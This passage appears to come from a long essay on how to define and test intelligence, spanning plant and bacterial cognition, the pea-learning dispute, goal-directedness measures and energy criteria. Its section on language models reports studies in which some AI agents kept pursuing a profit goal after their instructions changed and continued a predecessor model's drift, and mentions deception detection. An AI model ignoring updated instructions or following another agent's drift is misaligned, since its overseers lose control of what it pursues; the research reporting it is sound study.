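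There is much less evidence that bacteria sort situations into kinds. Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. It has receptors for particular molecules, which evolved because those molecules usually come with food, and nothing in the tagging system lets the cell learn that one of them is useless. The plant scientist Anthony Trewavas gives a more promising example in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026). An amoeba will eat a cyst of the single-celled organism *Euglena* but reject a grain of sand of the same size. This may be sorting, or the amoeba may only be detecting one molecule on the cyst's surface. An experimenter could test this by offering the amoeba unfamiliar prey and sand coated with molecules from the cyst.

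### The dispute over plant intelligence

Since 2003 Trewavas has defined intelligence as "adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual". He took the definition from a 1974 book on animal behaviour by Stenhouse, who was looking for an alternative to rigid instinct. "Adaptive" means that the behaviour improves the chance of survival. Most plant behaviour is growth, which Trewavas thinks people overlook because it is slow.

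Trewavas's main example comes from Sonia Sultan's experiments with inbred lines of *Polygonum*, a small flowering plant. In dry soil the plants grew far more root and much less shoot than in good conditions. In shade they grew larger leaves. Each change helps the plant get what it is short of, so by his definition each is intelligent.

Other evidence concerns the root tip. Charles and Francis Darwin observed in 1880 that pressing, burning or cutting the tip makes the part above it bend away (Pecere, 2026, *Plant cognition after Darwin*). They compared the tip to the brain of a simple animal, but noted that plants have no nerves. František Baluška, Stefano Mancuso and colleagues have revived the comparison. They point out that a root without its cap keeps growing in its previous direction, regardless of the obstacles or resources around it.

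This is good evidence that the tip does the sensing for its neighbours, but that alone does not make it a brain. Taiz and colleagues observe that other parts of a plant also control growth at a distance. Leaves, for example, detect day length and cause the shoot tip to form flowers, and ripening fruit can trigger the death of the whole plant. If this kind of control made the root tip a command centre, leaves and fruit would be command centres too. Taiz and colleagues add that other researchers have traced supposedly brain-like electrical rhythms in root tips to faults in the electrode measurements.

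Trewavas also relies on evidence from inside cells. His group modified plants to track calcium levels inside them, and found that touch or wind changed the levels within about a tenth of a second. Eight different environmental signals each produced a distinct pattern. Trewavas calls this learning about the environment, but a distinct reaction to each signal is learning only if it changes how the plant reacts later. Priming is a better example. A plant that has survived a pest or disease often defends itself faster or more strongly the next time, and *Plant intelligence dux* (Trewavas, 2024) cites a review that lists 15 published cases of established plant memory. Even Taiz and colleagues accept that the Venus flytrap has a kind of short-term memory, since it counts touches to its trigger hairs.

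Both sides agree that plants respond to signals, and that at least some plants keep a trace of earlier ones. They disagree about whether this counts as intelligence. Trewavas's definition has the advantage that, unlike IQ, it can be applied to other species. Its weakness is that it applies to everything alive, as he says. Wang, who contrasts intelligence with fixed ability, could classify the drought response as instinct if the plant is following an inherited rule to grow more root in dry soil. Trewavas would reject the contrast, because he agrees with critics of the idea that animals have rigid, inborn behaviour.

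The argument has recently moved from plants to the quotations used to support plant intelligence. Kingsland and Taiz (2024), in *Plant "intelligence" and the misuse of historical sources as evidence*, accused supporters of plant intelligence of altering quotations from eminent scientists and taking them out of context. One sentence supporters had attributed to Darwin was not genuine. Calvo, Raja and Segundo-Ortin (2024), in *Don't jump the gun quite yet*, conceded that point and agreed that the field needs more evidence. They replied that they study behaviour, whereas their critics study how plant tissues work, and that physiology alone does not settle questions about animal intelligence either. Trewavas rejected the whole critique and complained that Kingsland and Taiz never define intelligence.

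Peter Nick summed up the exchange for the journal that published it and found that four years of debate had produced no new experiments designed to test the question. In *Understanding otherness*, Nick (2025) proposes that researchers test for abilities that intelligence requires, such as learning from experience, anticipating future challenges, and adjusting to contradictory signals. Rosciglione (2026) sets a similar threshold for cognition in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*. The organism must combine several signals according to context, select among alternative responses, use information that persists after the stimulus ends, and adjust as a whole in a way that simple stimulus and response could not explain. Rosciglione thinks plant research supports a minimal, unconscious cognition of this kind, but not intelligence in the sense of deliberate problem-solving. These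 thresholds are more useful than Trewavas's definition for deciding what to test, because a plant could fail them.

### Can a pea plant learn?

The best-known experiment of this sort copied Pavlov, who taught dogs to salivate at a metronome by sounding it before he fed them. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, used blue light in place of food and the breeze from a small fan in place of the metronome. They grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each at the base of a Y-shaped tube. Each seedling had three training sessions a day for three days, and in each session the fan started an hour before the light. The fan was always in the same arm as the light for some plants and always in the opposite arm for others. The light moved between the arms, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear.

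On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to grow into one arm or the other, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit. The other 19, the controls, got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last shone. Of the plants given the fan, 62% in one group and 69% in the other grew into the arm where it predicted light.

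These percentages come to 17 plants out of 26, and a tossed coin gives 17 or more heads in 26 throws about one time in twelve. The result is impressive only because the controls behaved so consistently. Taiz and colleagues found that consistency very surprising, since nobody had reported that seedlings remember the direction of the previous day's light. They suspected that the tube was responsible, because a shoot tip that strayed into the lit arm during training could not straighten up and would have to keep growing there. Gagliano and colleagues did check, at least in a pilot run, that no tip had entered an arm before the test day.

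Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and stricter scoring.

| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Plants counted in the main groups | 45 | 203 |
| Who scored the plants | The experimenters | An observer with no other part in the experiment |
| Controls | All grew towards the last light | Slight tendency to grow towards the last light |
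| Chance of so large a difference if the fan had no effect | 0.3% and 0.2% | 34% and 39% |

About 40% of Markel's plants grew too fast or too slowly to be counted. Markel also considered whether the breeze could explain the original result by merely disturbing the plants' growth towards the last light. The tested plants would then grow at random while the controls would not, which could look like learning.

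Gagliano and colleagues answered in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel's light had not worked as a stimulus. Pavlov could not have taught a dog with food that did not make it salivate. They suggested that light had leaked between Markel's tubes, which stood closer together than their own. In their own second experiment, seedlings trained at the wrong phase of their daily cycle had also stopped responding reliably to light, and showed no learning. Markel (2020) replied in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that the extra background light was small compared with the light inside each tube. An hour of light from above is also a weak stimulus, since thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend by the end of it.

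Markel's experiment was the better test of whether the fan has an effect, because it was larger and the scorer did not know which treatment each plant had received. But, as Markel acknowledges, it cannot show that peas are unable to learn, because the light did not reliably attract the plants. For now, associative learning in plants is unproved. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of older experiments, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. Yet *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, describes the 2016 pea result as demonstrated.

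Success in the maze would have shown that a plant can connect two signals, which is more than keeping a trace of one, but not that it can sort them. Gagliano and colleagues suggest testing whether plants trained with one cue also respond to similar cues they have not encountered, which would come closer to showing sorting.

### Do "learning" and "memory" still mean the same thing?

Researchers in basal cognition look for such abilities in all organisms. According to *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025), these researchers start from capacities that biologists have reported in bacteria, including memory, learning, decision-making, perception and anticipation. They then look for the mechanisms behind these capacities and investigate whether evolution has preserved them in more complex organisms.

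Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims describe three objections. Loy and colleagues argue that there is no firm evidence that "memory" in an organism without neurons resembles the memory psychologists study. The bacterium's tags, for example, record one quantity for a few seconds and affect one action, while a person who remembers where the bread is kept can use that fact to make lunch, direct a guest or write a shopping list.

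Carrie Figdor objects that the same feedback equations can describe a cell and an animal but leave out how the two are related, both evolutionarily and conceptually. Feedback equations also describe thermostats, so a good fit is weak evidence of cognition. Fred Adams objects that cognition requires mental states that present things in a particular way. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. If cognition requires such states, looking for it in bacteria is a mistake.

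Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply by pointing to the study of how bodies develop. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of "development" either, but they learned a great deal by comparing species. In the 1980s, for example, researchers found that closely related genes lay out the body from head to tail in flies and many other animals. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, had called it futile in 1963 to look for matching genes in distantly related animals. Chauncey Maher makes a similar point about plants in the letter *Experiment Rather Than Define*, arguing that Taiz and colleagues exaggerate the role of definitions.

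The comparison is a good reason to let the research continue, but it doesn't answer Loy and colleagues. Researchers studying development discovered a shared mechanism, whereas those studying basal cognition start with capacities that look alike and still have to find out whether the mechanisms match. Trewavas points to 20 genes for calcium signalling that have counterparts in thale cress and humans. But human muscles also depend on calcium signals, and nobody thinks that makes them intelligent. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims themselves doubt that comparing mechanisms will by itself transform cognitive science, and they warn that similar abilities can evolve separately.

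We can therefore reasonably say that a bacterium has a memory, as long as we say what kind. But this doesn't mean that it has a small amount of whatever people have.

### Is text enough of an environment?

For a language model that handles only text, the environment is the text it receives. The model can respond to a request, keep track of what has changed during a conversation, and tell a complaint from a joke even when the wording is new. Legg and Hutter's definition requires no other kind of input, because an observation can be any string of symbols. Many researchers also seem to separate perception from having a body, since in Højer and colleagues' survey far more respondents chose perception as a criterion than embodiment.

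A text-only system has no access to anything that nobody has put into words. It can learn that a mug is chipped only if someone else has seen the chip and described it. This limit matters a great deal under Gubrud's definition of AGI, since a machine cannot run a mine or fly an aircraft from written descriptions alone, but it matters much less if AGI means doing intellectual work at a computer. Dodig-Crnkovic recommends that developers of AGI imitate the way living bodies process information, but this advice on how to build AGI is not evidence that a system without a body cannot be intelligent.

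Most leading models now accept images, so researchers can test their vision directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front without steam. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and 58% of the questions include an image.

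The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a much stricter standard that required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19%. The top nine scored 83% to 97% on groups without images and 64% to 89% on groups with them.

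Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects, often by one. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model from another company found almost the same share. More reasoning helped little with vision. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its score under the strict standard by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision.

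Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so these figures do not show how often models misread ordinary pictures. Four people tried the original question in each group, and 91% of their answers were right, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of the four could answer. A person who was right 91% of the time and slipped at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the totals. Across a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse.

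A model that miscounts a bunch of keys has usually still recognised them as keys. It struggles to track where each key is and which ones overlap, so it can be good at classifying objects and still see poorly. Classification sometimes fails too. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a famous puzzle without noticing that the question differed in a crucial detail. Earlier models similarly mistook unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 for Tetris.

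If reliable sight were part of what defines intelligence, judgments about whether AI is intelligent would be changing quickly. Under the strict standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the vision questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. But Kelly and colleagues used still pictures and gave the models no tools, so a model could not enlarge part of an image. A person unsure how many keys are on a ring can pick it up and spread the keys out, and a test with photographs cannot show whether an AI agent could do the same.

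## How can we tell whether a system has goals?

A smoke alarm recognises smoke, but nobody thinks it wants the fire put out. Many definitions of intelligence require goals as well as recognition, and goals are harder to observe. With Legg and Hutter's formula, the tester doesn't have to work out a system's goals, because the tester supplies the rewards. But we still need another way to find out what a rat, a cell or an AI model is pursuing when nobody has set up a reward.

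Behaviour is goal-directed if the agent adjusts it to keep pursuing what it wants when the outcome, or the way to reach it, changes. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers test for this in different ways, and a system can pass one test and fail another.

### Spoiling the reward

A rat that presses a lever for food may be doing so because it wants the food or out of habit, and the two look identical until something changes. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver who takes the usual turn out of habit despite knowing that construction work has blocked the road.

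According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, an act is goal-directed only if the agent knows what the act brings about and chooses it by means of some internal representation of the outcome it wants. *The three principles of action* describes a test for each requirement. The experimenter can change what the lever does, for instance so that pressing it stops the food from coming, or can make the food itself unattractive. Psychologists call the second method outcome devaluation. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives a typical procedure:

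1. The rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. On each of three days, the experimenter gives the rat the same food without any need to press, then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. Control rats get a harmless saline injection.
3. The next day the rat can press the lever for ten minutes, but no food comes.
4. A day later the lever delivers food again.

The third step leaves out the food because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now produces something nasty. Without the food, the rat will press less than the controls only if it combines two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food made it ill. The last step checks that the rat no longer likes the food. Some experimenters train each rat with two foods and make only one unappealing, as in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual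 choices*, so that they can compare each rat with itself.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating sucrose pellets pressed a lever as much as the controls while no pellets came. Once pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the controls, which shows that they disliked the pellets. Their dislike had not affected their earlier pressing, so that pressing counts as a habit. The test classifies an act rather than the whole animal, because the same rat may press for the food early in training and out of habit after weeks of practice.

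### When the reward isn't really spoiled

If an agent keeps acting as before after the outcome is devalued, the test doesn't show whether it is acting out of habit or still wants the outcome. This ambiguity matters for every later attempt to detect goals.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think psychologists have confused the two in people. In an influential experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they were sick of it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies did not find this effect of training. Two of the three teams noticed that most of their participants hadn't adjusted their pressing at all, and concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

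Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could take it home. The researchers replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth real money, and after training told participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly cut back on pressing for gold. Most of the other 36 also cut back, but by less, and they tended to rate gold as less unpleasant than the 71 did. More training did not produce more habits. About 77% of the three-day group clearly cut back, compared with 56% of the one-day group.

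The team also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28, so weak devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but not necessarily all. The comparison with the money experiment is imperfect, because a reward that costs money gives a stronger reason to stop than a snack that has merely become unappealing. Still, the experiment shows that psychologists should check whether the outcome has lost its value for each person before calling an act a habit.

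### Do cells and tissues have goals?

Biologists can't test a patch of skin for goals by making it dislike a food, so they look for other signs. The usual ones are persistence, which means returning to the same outcome after a disturbance, and plasticity, which means reaching that outcome from different starting points or by different routes.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, consider these two signs enough for the simplest kind of goal. They count a home thermostat as an agent, and they say that a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if the pregnancy ends in miscarriage. In their view, a system has a goal whenever treating it as having one helps people predict and control it. They do not claim that cells plan or feel as people do.

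Levin and Resnik's evidence comes largely from experiments on how cells coordinate growth through electrical signals. In one, a simple trigger made cells build an eye. In another, a 24-hour treatment led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. The experimenters did not direct each cell or gene. Levin and Resnik argue that knowing the molecules involved was not enough to discover these abilities, and that researchers found them by treating groups of cells as problem-solvers.

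A small trigger with a large result is weak evidence of a goal, since one keystroke can start a long computer program. Levin and Resnik also mention embryos that still reach a normal shape after something disturbs their surroundings or parts, and these are better evidence. But even persistence and plasticity together can be misleading, because a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if nudged.

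In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) proposes a stricter criterion that rules out the marble. A goal-directed system can accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, as the pig does when it walks away from visible food to get round a fence. The marble never climbs over the rim to reach a lower place outside. Watson also compares a whole with its parts, and argues that an organism has its own agency to the extent that it solves problems its cells could not.

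Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, object that Levin's writing often leaves unclear whether cells really have goals or only behave as if they did. They suggest separating two questions. One is whether a thing is a candidate for having goals. Their test for this is whether it could maintain itself and reproduce for a while if moved to a random place within its normal environment.

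- A human gene fails, because a cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA.
- Most tissues and organs fail, because a surgeon would have to connect them to a blood supply.
- Most cells and whole organisms pass.
- Many insect colonies pass. Beekeepers routinely move whole hives.

Passing the test only makes something a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron call the test crude, and they do not try to settle whether a bacterium represents the food it swims towards. The test seems to detect independence more than goals. A newborn baby would fail because it could not survive alone in a random spot, but it plainly tries to feed.

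Their other question is whether mentioning a goal explains anything, and this applies even to things that aren't candidates for having goals. "The heart is for pumping blood" summarizes what would otherwise take a book about fluids, muscles and nerves. Such a statement is useful if it leaves out detail the reader doesn't need or suggests something to test, and harmful if it misdirects research. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

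On Bourrat and Barron's view, it can be useful to describe a regrowing leg as aiming at a certain shape, but any real goal belongs to the animal. They can accept all of Levin's experimental results and still reject the conclusion that tissues are agents.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Levin's practical test draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An engineer could predict a chess engine's next move from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from what its program is built to do, which he called the design stance. An opponent will usually predict better by assuming that the engine wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that its success at prediction justifies saying that a system has goals.

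*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict an agent by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and sees cheese at the left or right end. The observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but may be bad at getting it. A single number, β, stands for how reliably it pursues the cheese. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, then:

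Chance of moving towards the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to choose the cheese. "Maximum entropy" means that, for any given rate of success, the predicted behaviour is as random as that rate allows, so the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal. The observer then picks the β that best fits the mouse's real behaviour and calculates:

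MEG = average ln(probability predicted for the actual move) − ln(1/2)

The last term, about −0.69, is the score for guessing at random between two directions. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is about 0.69, which predicts the same 80%. The average is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Average with the best β | MEG |
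|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, because the cheese determines its behaviour as completely as it would if the mouse always ran towards it. The only difference is that β is negative, and MacDermott and colleagues note that such cases could be marked with a minus sign. An agent that makes more decisions can get a higher score, since each decision adds evidence.

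They also tried the measure in a small grid world where a simulated agent has to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the best possible agent scored lower for pursuing it. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal because an agent is more likely to succeed by accident.

The score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as doing what it does, so measuring how far a language model aims at its own output would be pointless. An observer who tests only whether a mouse is seeking cheese will miss its goal if it is heading for water. MacDermott and colleagues therefore do not take a low score as evidence that the agent has no goal.

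### Does a language model use the ability it has?

MEG mixes up wanting and being able. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may reach the cheese only 60% of the time while trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's result with the result it could have had by fully using its abilities:

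Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Its towers would average 15 cm if it chose blocks at random and 17 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure them. They actually average 16 cm, so the model scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

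The researchers estimated ability by testing each part of a task on its own. They recorded how accurately a model measured a single block, for example, and then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well during the whole task. There were four tasks, each with three to five simulated blocks:

- Build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements that are slightly wrong each time but that the model can repeat.
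- Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- Work out that division and also build it, although one action in five goes wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Do all of this without being told the heights.

In March and April 2025 they tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

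Developers train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early in these tests may be pursuing that aim instead of the user's. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility, and say that their score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. The eight models are also old by now, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the simulator's replies.

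In a later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids to a goal square. It always chose an optimal move on open grids, but did so only 67% of the time in mazes. The researchers then trained a separate program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on this reconstructed map. Some of those matches must be chance, since two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. The finding still supports the idea that many wrong moves came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

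When the same model had to use a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. This looks very much like a habit, in which an old association still affects behaviour after the object stops being useful.

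*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the rat experiment. Agents traded simulated shares for 15 rounds with instructions to maximise profit. The researchers then rewrote the original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions, and the agents continued for 10 rounds with their earlier trades still visible to them. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched.

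In another test, the agents took over from an older model that had already drifted from its instructions. Several agents that had kept to their goal when working alone continued to drift as the older model had. Only GPT-5.1 reliably followed its instructions across all the tests.

The models that kept pursuing profit are hard to interpret for the same reason as the people who kept pressing for snacks. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had overlooked the new instructions or had noticed them and followed their past behaviour anyway. A test closer to the devaluation test would keep the instructions unchanged. For example, a user could ask an agent to book a flight, mention later that the trip is cancelled, and see whether the agent stops looking for flights without being told to.

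### Does the goal depend on who is looking?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. The same run is consistent with all of these goals, and the observer decides which to test. If a second mouse enters the maze and the first moves away from the cheese, the first may have no interest in it or may be bluffing. The paper concludes that a score like MEG only shows how well the observer's model fits the system.

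They do not think looking inside the system solves this, because a researcher who trains a program to detect goals has to choose the examples it learns from. The same objection applies to Arghal and colleagues' maps, since the researchers decided in advance that the map should contain an agent, a goal and walls.

It is harder to infer goals from behaviour in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good first guesses about what an animal wants, so we can infer some of its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Many combinations of the two could predict the same behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which one is correct.

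Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer, but they say it is still empirical, because a claim about a goal leads to predictions that can fail. Two people who disagree about whether the mouse wants any food or only cheese can put down some bread and see whether the mouse eats it. Devaluation works in the same way, by distinguishing between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well.

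This reply seems right but incomplete. Two observers who agree on the cheese and the two directions will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse in the example, and an observer who insists that the mouse is indifferent to cheese will predict its behavior less accurately. Experiments can rule out many goals, but they can't always narrow the list to one. We therefore can't fully specify the question of whether a system has a goal until we name the goal and the alternatives to it.

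### A bacterium, a chess engine and an AI agent

| Test | Bacterium swimming to food | Chess engine | AI agent with a user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | Resembles a habit | Passes if a programmer changes what counts as winning | Varies between models |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, in a simple form | Yes, within a game | Often |
| Bourrat and Barron's relocation test | A candidate | Would fail, but the test is for living things | Would fail, but the test is for living things |
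| MEG | Probably low for each movement | High for winning | High if the user's goal predicts its actions |
| Everitt and colleagues' measure | No obvious way to apply it | Probably close to 1 | Below 1 for most models tested in 2025 |

The bacterium does worst where the value of the outcome matters, because it apparently cannot learn to ignore useless chemicals that attract it. It never learned this response, so the response is not strictly a habit. The bacterium's MEG would be low because it tumbles randomly, although the evidence of a goal would add up over many movements.

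A typical chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reversed the scoring, the engine would try to lose from its next move onward, without retraining. It also gives up pieces to win later, which is Watson's stricter sign of a goal. By these standards, a chess engine is more clearly goal-directed than a bacterium, though its goal is limited to chess.

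The AI agent gets its goal from someone else, but it can still pass most of these tests. An employee who carries out a manager's plan is pursuing a goal too. Bourrat and Barron's test is the exception, because the only goals they consider are survival and reproduction, and booking a flight for a user contributes to neither.

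## Must an intelligent system acquire its own energy?

A rat that presses a lever for food is feeding itself, but an AI agent that books a flight does nothing to keep its own computers running, because a company pays for the electricity. Whether this difference matters depends on what the energy criterion means. Some people take it to mean that an intelligent system must keep itself alive, and others that it must use energy efficiently. Writers on AI risk often claim that intelligent agents will try to acquire energy because it helps with almost any goal.

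A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A hummingbird keeps itself alive but needs a very large amount of sugar for its size. A pocket chess computer runs for weeks on a small battery that it cannot replace by itself.

### Keeping oneself alive

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for what they thought distinguishes living things. A cell makes the components of its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals the cell needs to make more of them. *OpenLife* (2026) explains that this account defines life by how its processes are organised, whatever the material. Later thinkers added that a living system's activity can be good or bad for it, depending on whether it helps the system keep existing.

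This is a theory of life, and claiming that agency or intelligence has the same requirements is a further step. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) takes part of that step by connecting human agency with caring for one's own precarious existence. It concludes that language models fall short of autonomous agency. Its objection concerns their independence more than their ability, since it accepts that they can hold conversations and carry out tasks.

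Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, found a way to measure the connection between information and survival. They call information semantic if a system needs it to go on existing. To test for it, a researcher compares what normally happens to the system with what happens after scrambling the match between the system and its surroundings:

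Value of information = viability normally − viability after scrambling

Viability is a score for the degree to which a system still exists at a chosen later time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as the score, because very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. Low entropy roughly means that the system stays within a small range of possible states. The probability of survival would be a simpler score, but it requires specifying exactly which states count as surviving.

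A bird that has hidden its winter food is more likely to die within the year if it is moved to a different forest, so its memory of the hiding places has a high value. By contrast, rocks swapped between fields will be just as intact a year later, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea will be about as strong after an hour.

Much of what a system knows may have no such value. Suppose an animal has one bit of information telling it which of two places contains food. If it also has 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival, only 1 of its 1,001 bits is semantic. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a simulated forager that survived equally well after researchers removed some of its information about the environment. Information can also do harm, as it would if a mutant bacterium detected food and swam away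 from it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the amount of semantic information a system has could measure its autonomous agency, and that anything alive must have a lot of it. They do not propose it as a definition of intelligence, and it would be a strange one, because an astronomer's knowledge of distant galaxies would count only if it helped the astronomer survive, for example by earning a salary.

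### A parasite, a patient and a data centre

A tapeworm relies on its host to find and digest food, but it builds its own body from what it absorbs, so it is autopoietic. If an experimenter moved adult tapeworms between similar hosts, most would probably survive, and their stored information would have as little value as a hurricane's. A tick would score higher on the measure because it starves unless it detects a passing animal. These results don't make dependence on a host a good test of intelligence, since every animal gets its energy from other organisms.

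A mathematician who is paralysed but fully awake, and who needs a ventilator and a feeding tube, shows that intelligence does not require acquiring one's own energy. Her cells still produce themselves, but she no longer obtains her own food or air. Her knowledge also does little to keep her alive, since the machines and nurses would carry on if she forgot every theorem she knew. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar case, an artificial pancreas that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. There, the device's information about the person keeps the person alive. Counting the mathematician and her machines as one system would change the result, but she can prove the same theorems wherever a researcher draws the boundary.

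Her intelligence could still count because human intelligence evolved to keep people alive, but the criterion would then depend on a system's history and no longer require the system to do anything for itself now. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid historical definitions partly because it is unclear how to apply them to things that did not evolve by natural selection.

A language model in a data centre does not make its chips or its electricity. Scrambling what it knows would not damage its computers by the next day. Over several years, its knowledge might affect whether it survives, because a company would probably delete a model that gave useless answers. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) considers the objection that such a model cannot be alive because it depends on machines and code it did not make. It replies that people often wrongly take self-replication to mean building everything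 from scratch. It also reports an argument by De Collibus that life and intelligence are separate, so a model's fluency is no evidence that it is alive. If that is right, a model's lack of life is also no evidence that it lacks intelligence.

Survival is a poor guide to intelligence in nature too. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species. Klotz cites one study in which birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die, and another in which larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. A large brain can evidently help an individual survive while making its species more likely to go extinct.

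### Using energy economically

Every physical system that processes information uses energy, and physics sets a minimum for part of the cost. To erase one bit of memory, a computer has to turn two possible states, 0 and 1, into a single state. This lowers the memory's entropy, so the computer must release at least this much heat:

Minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

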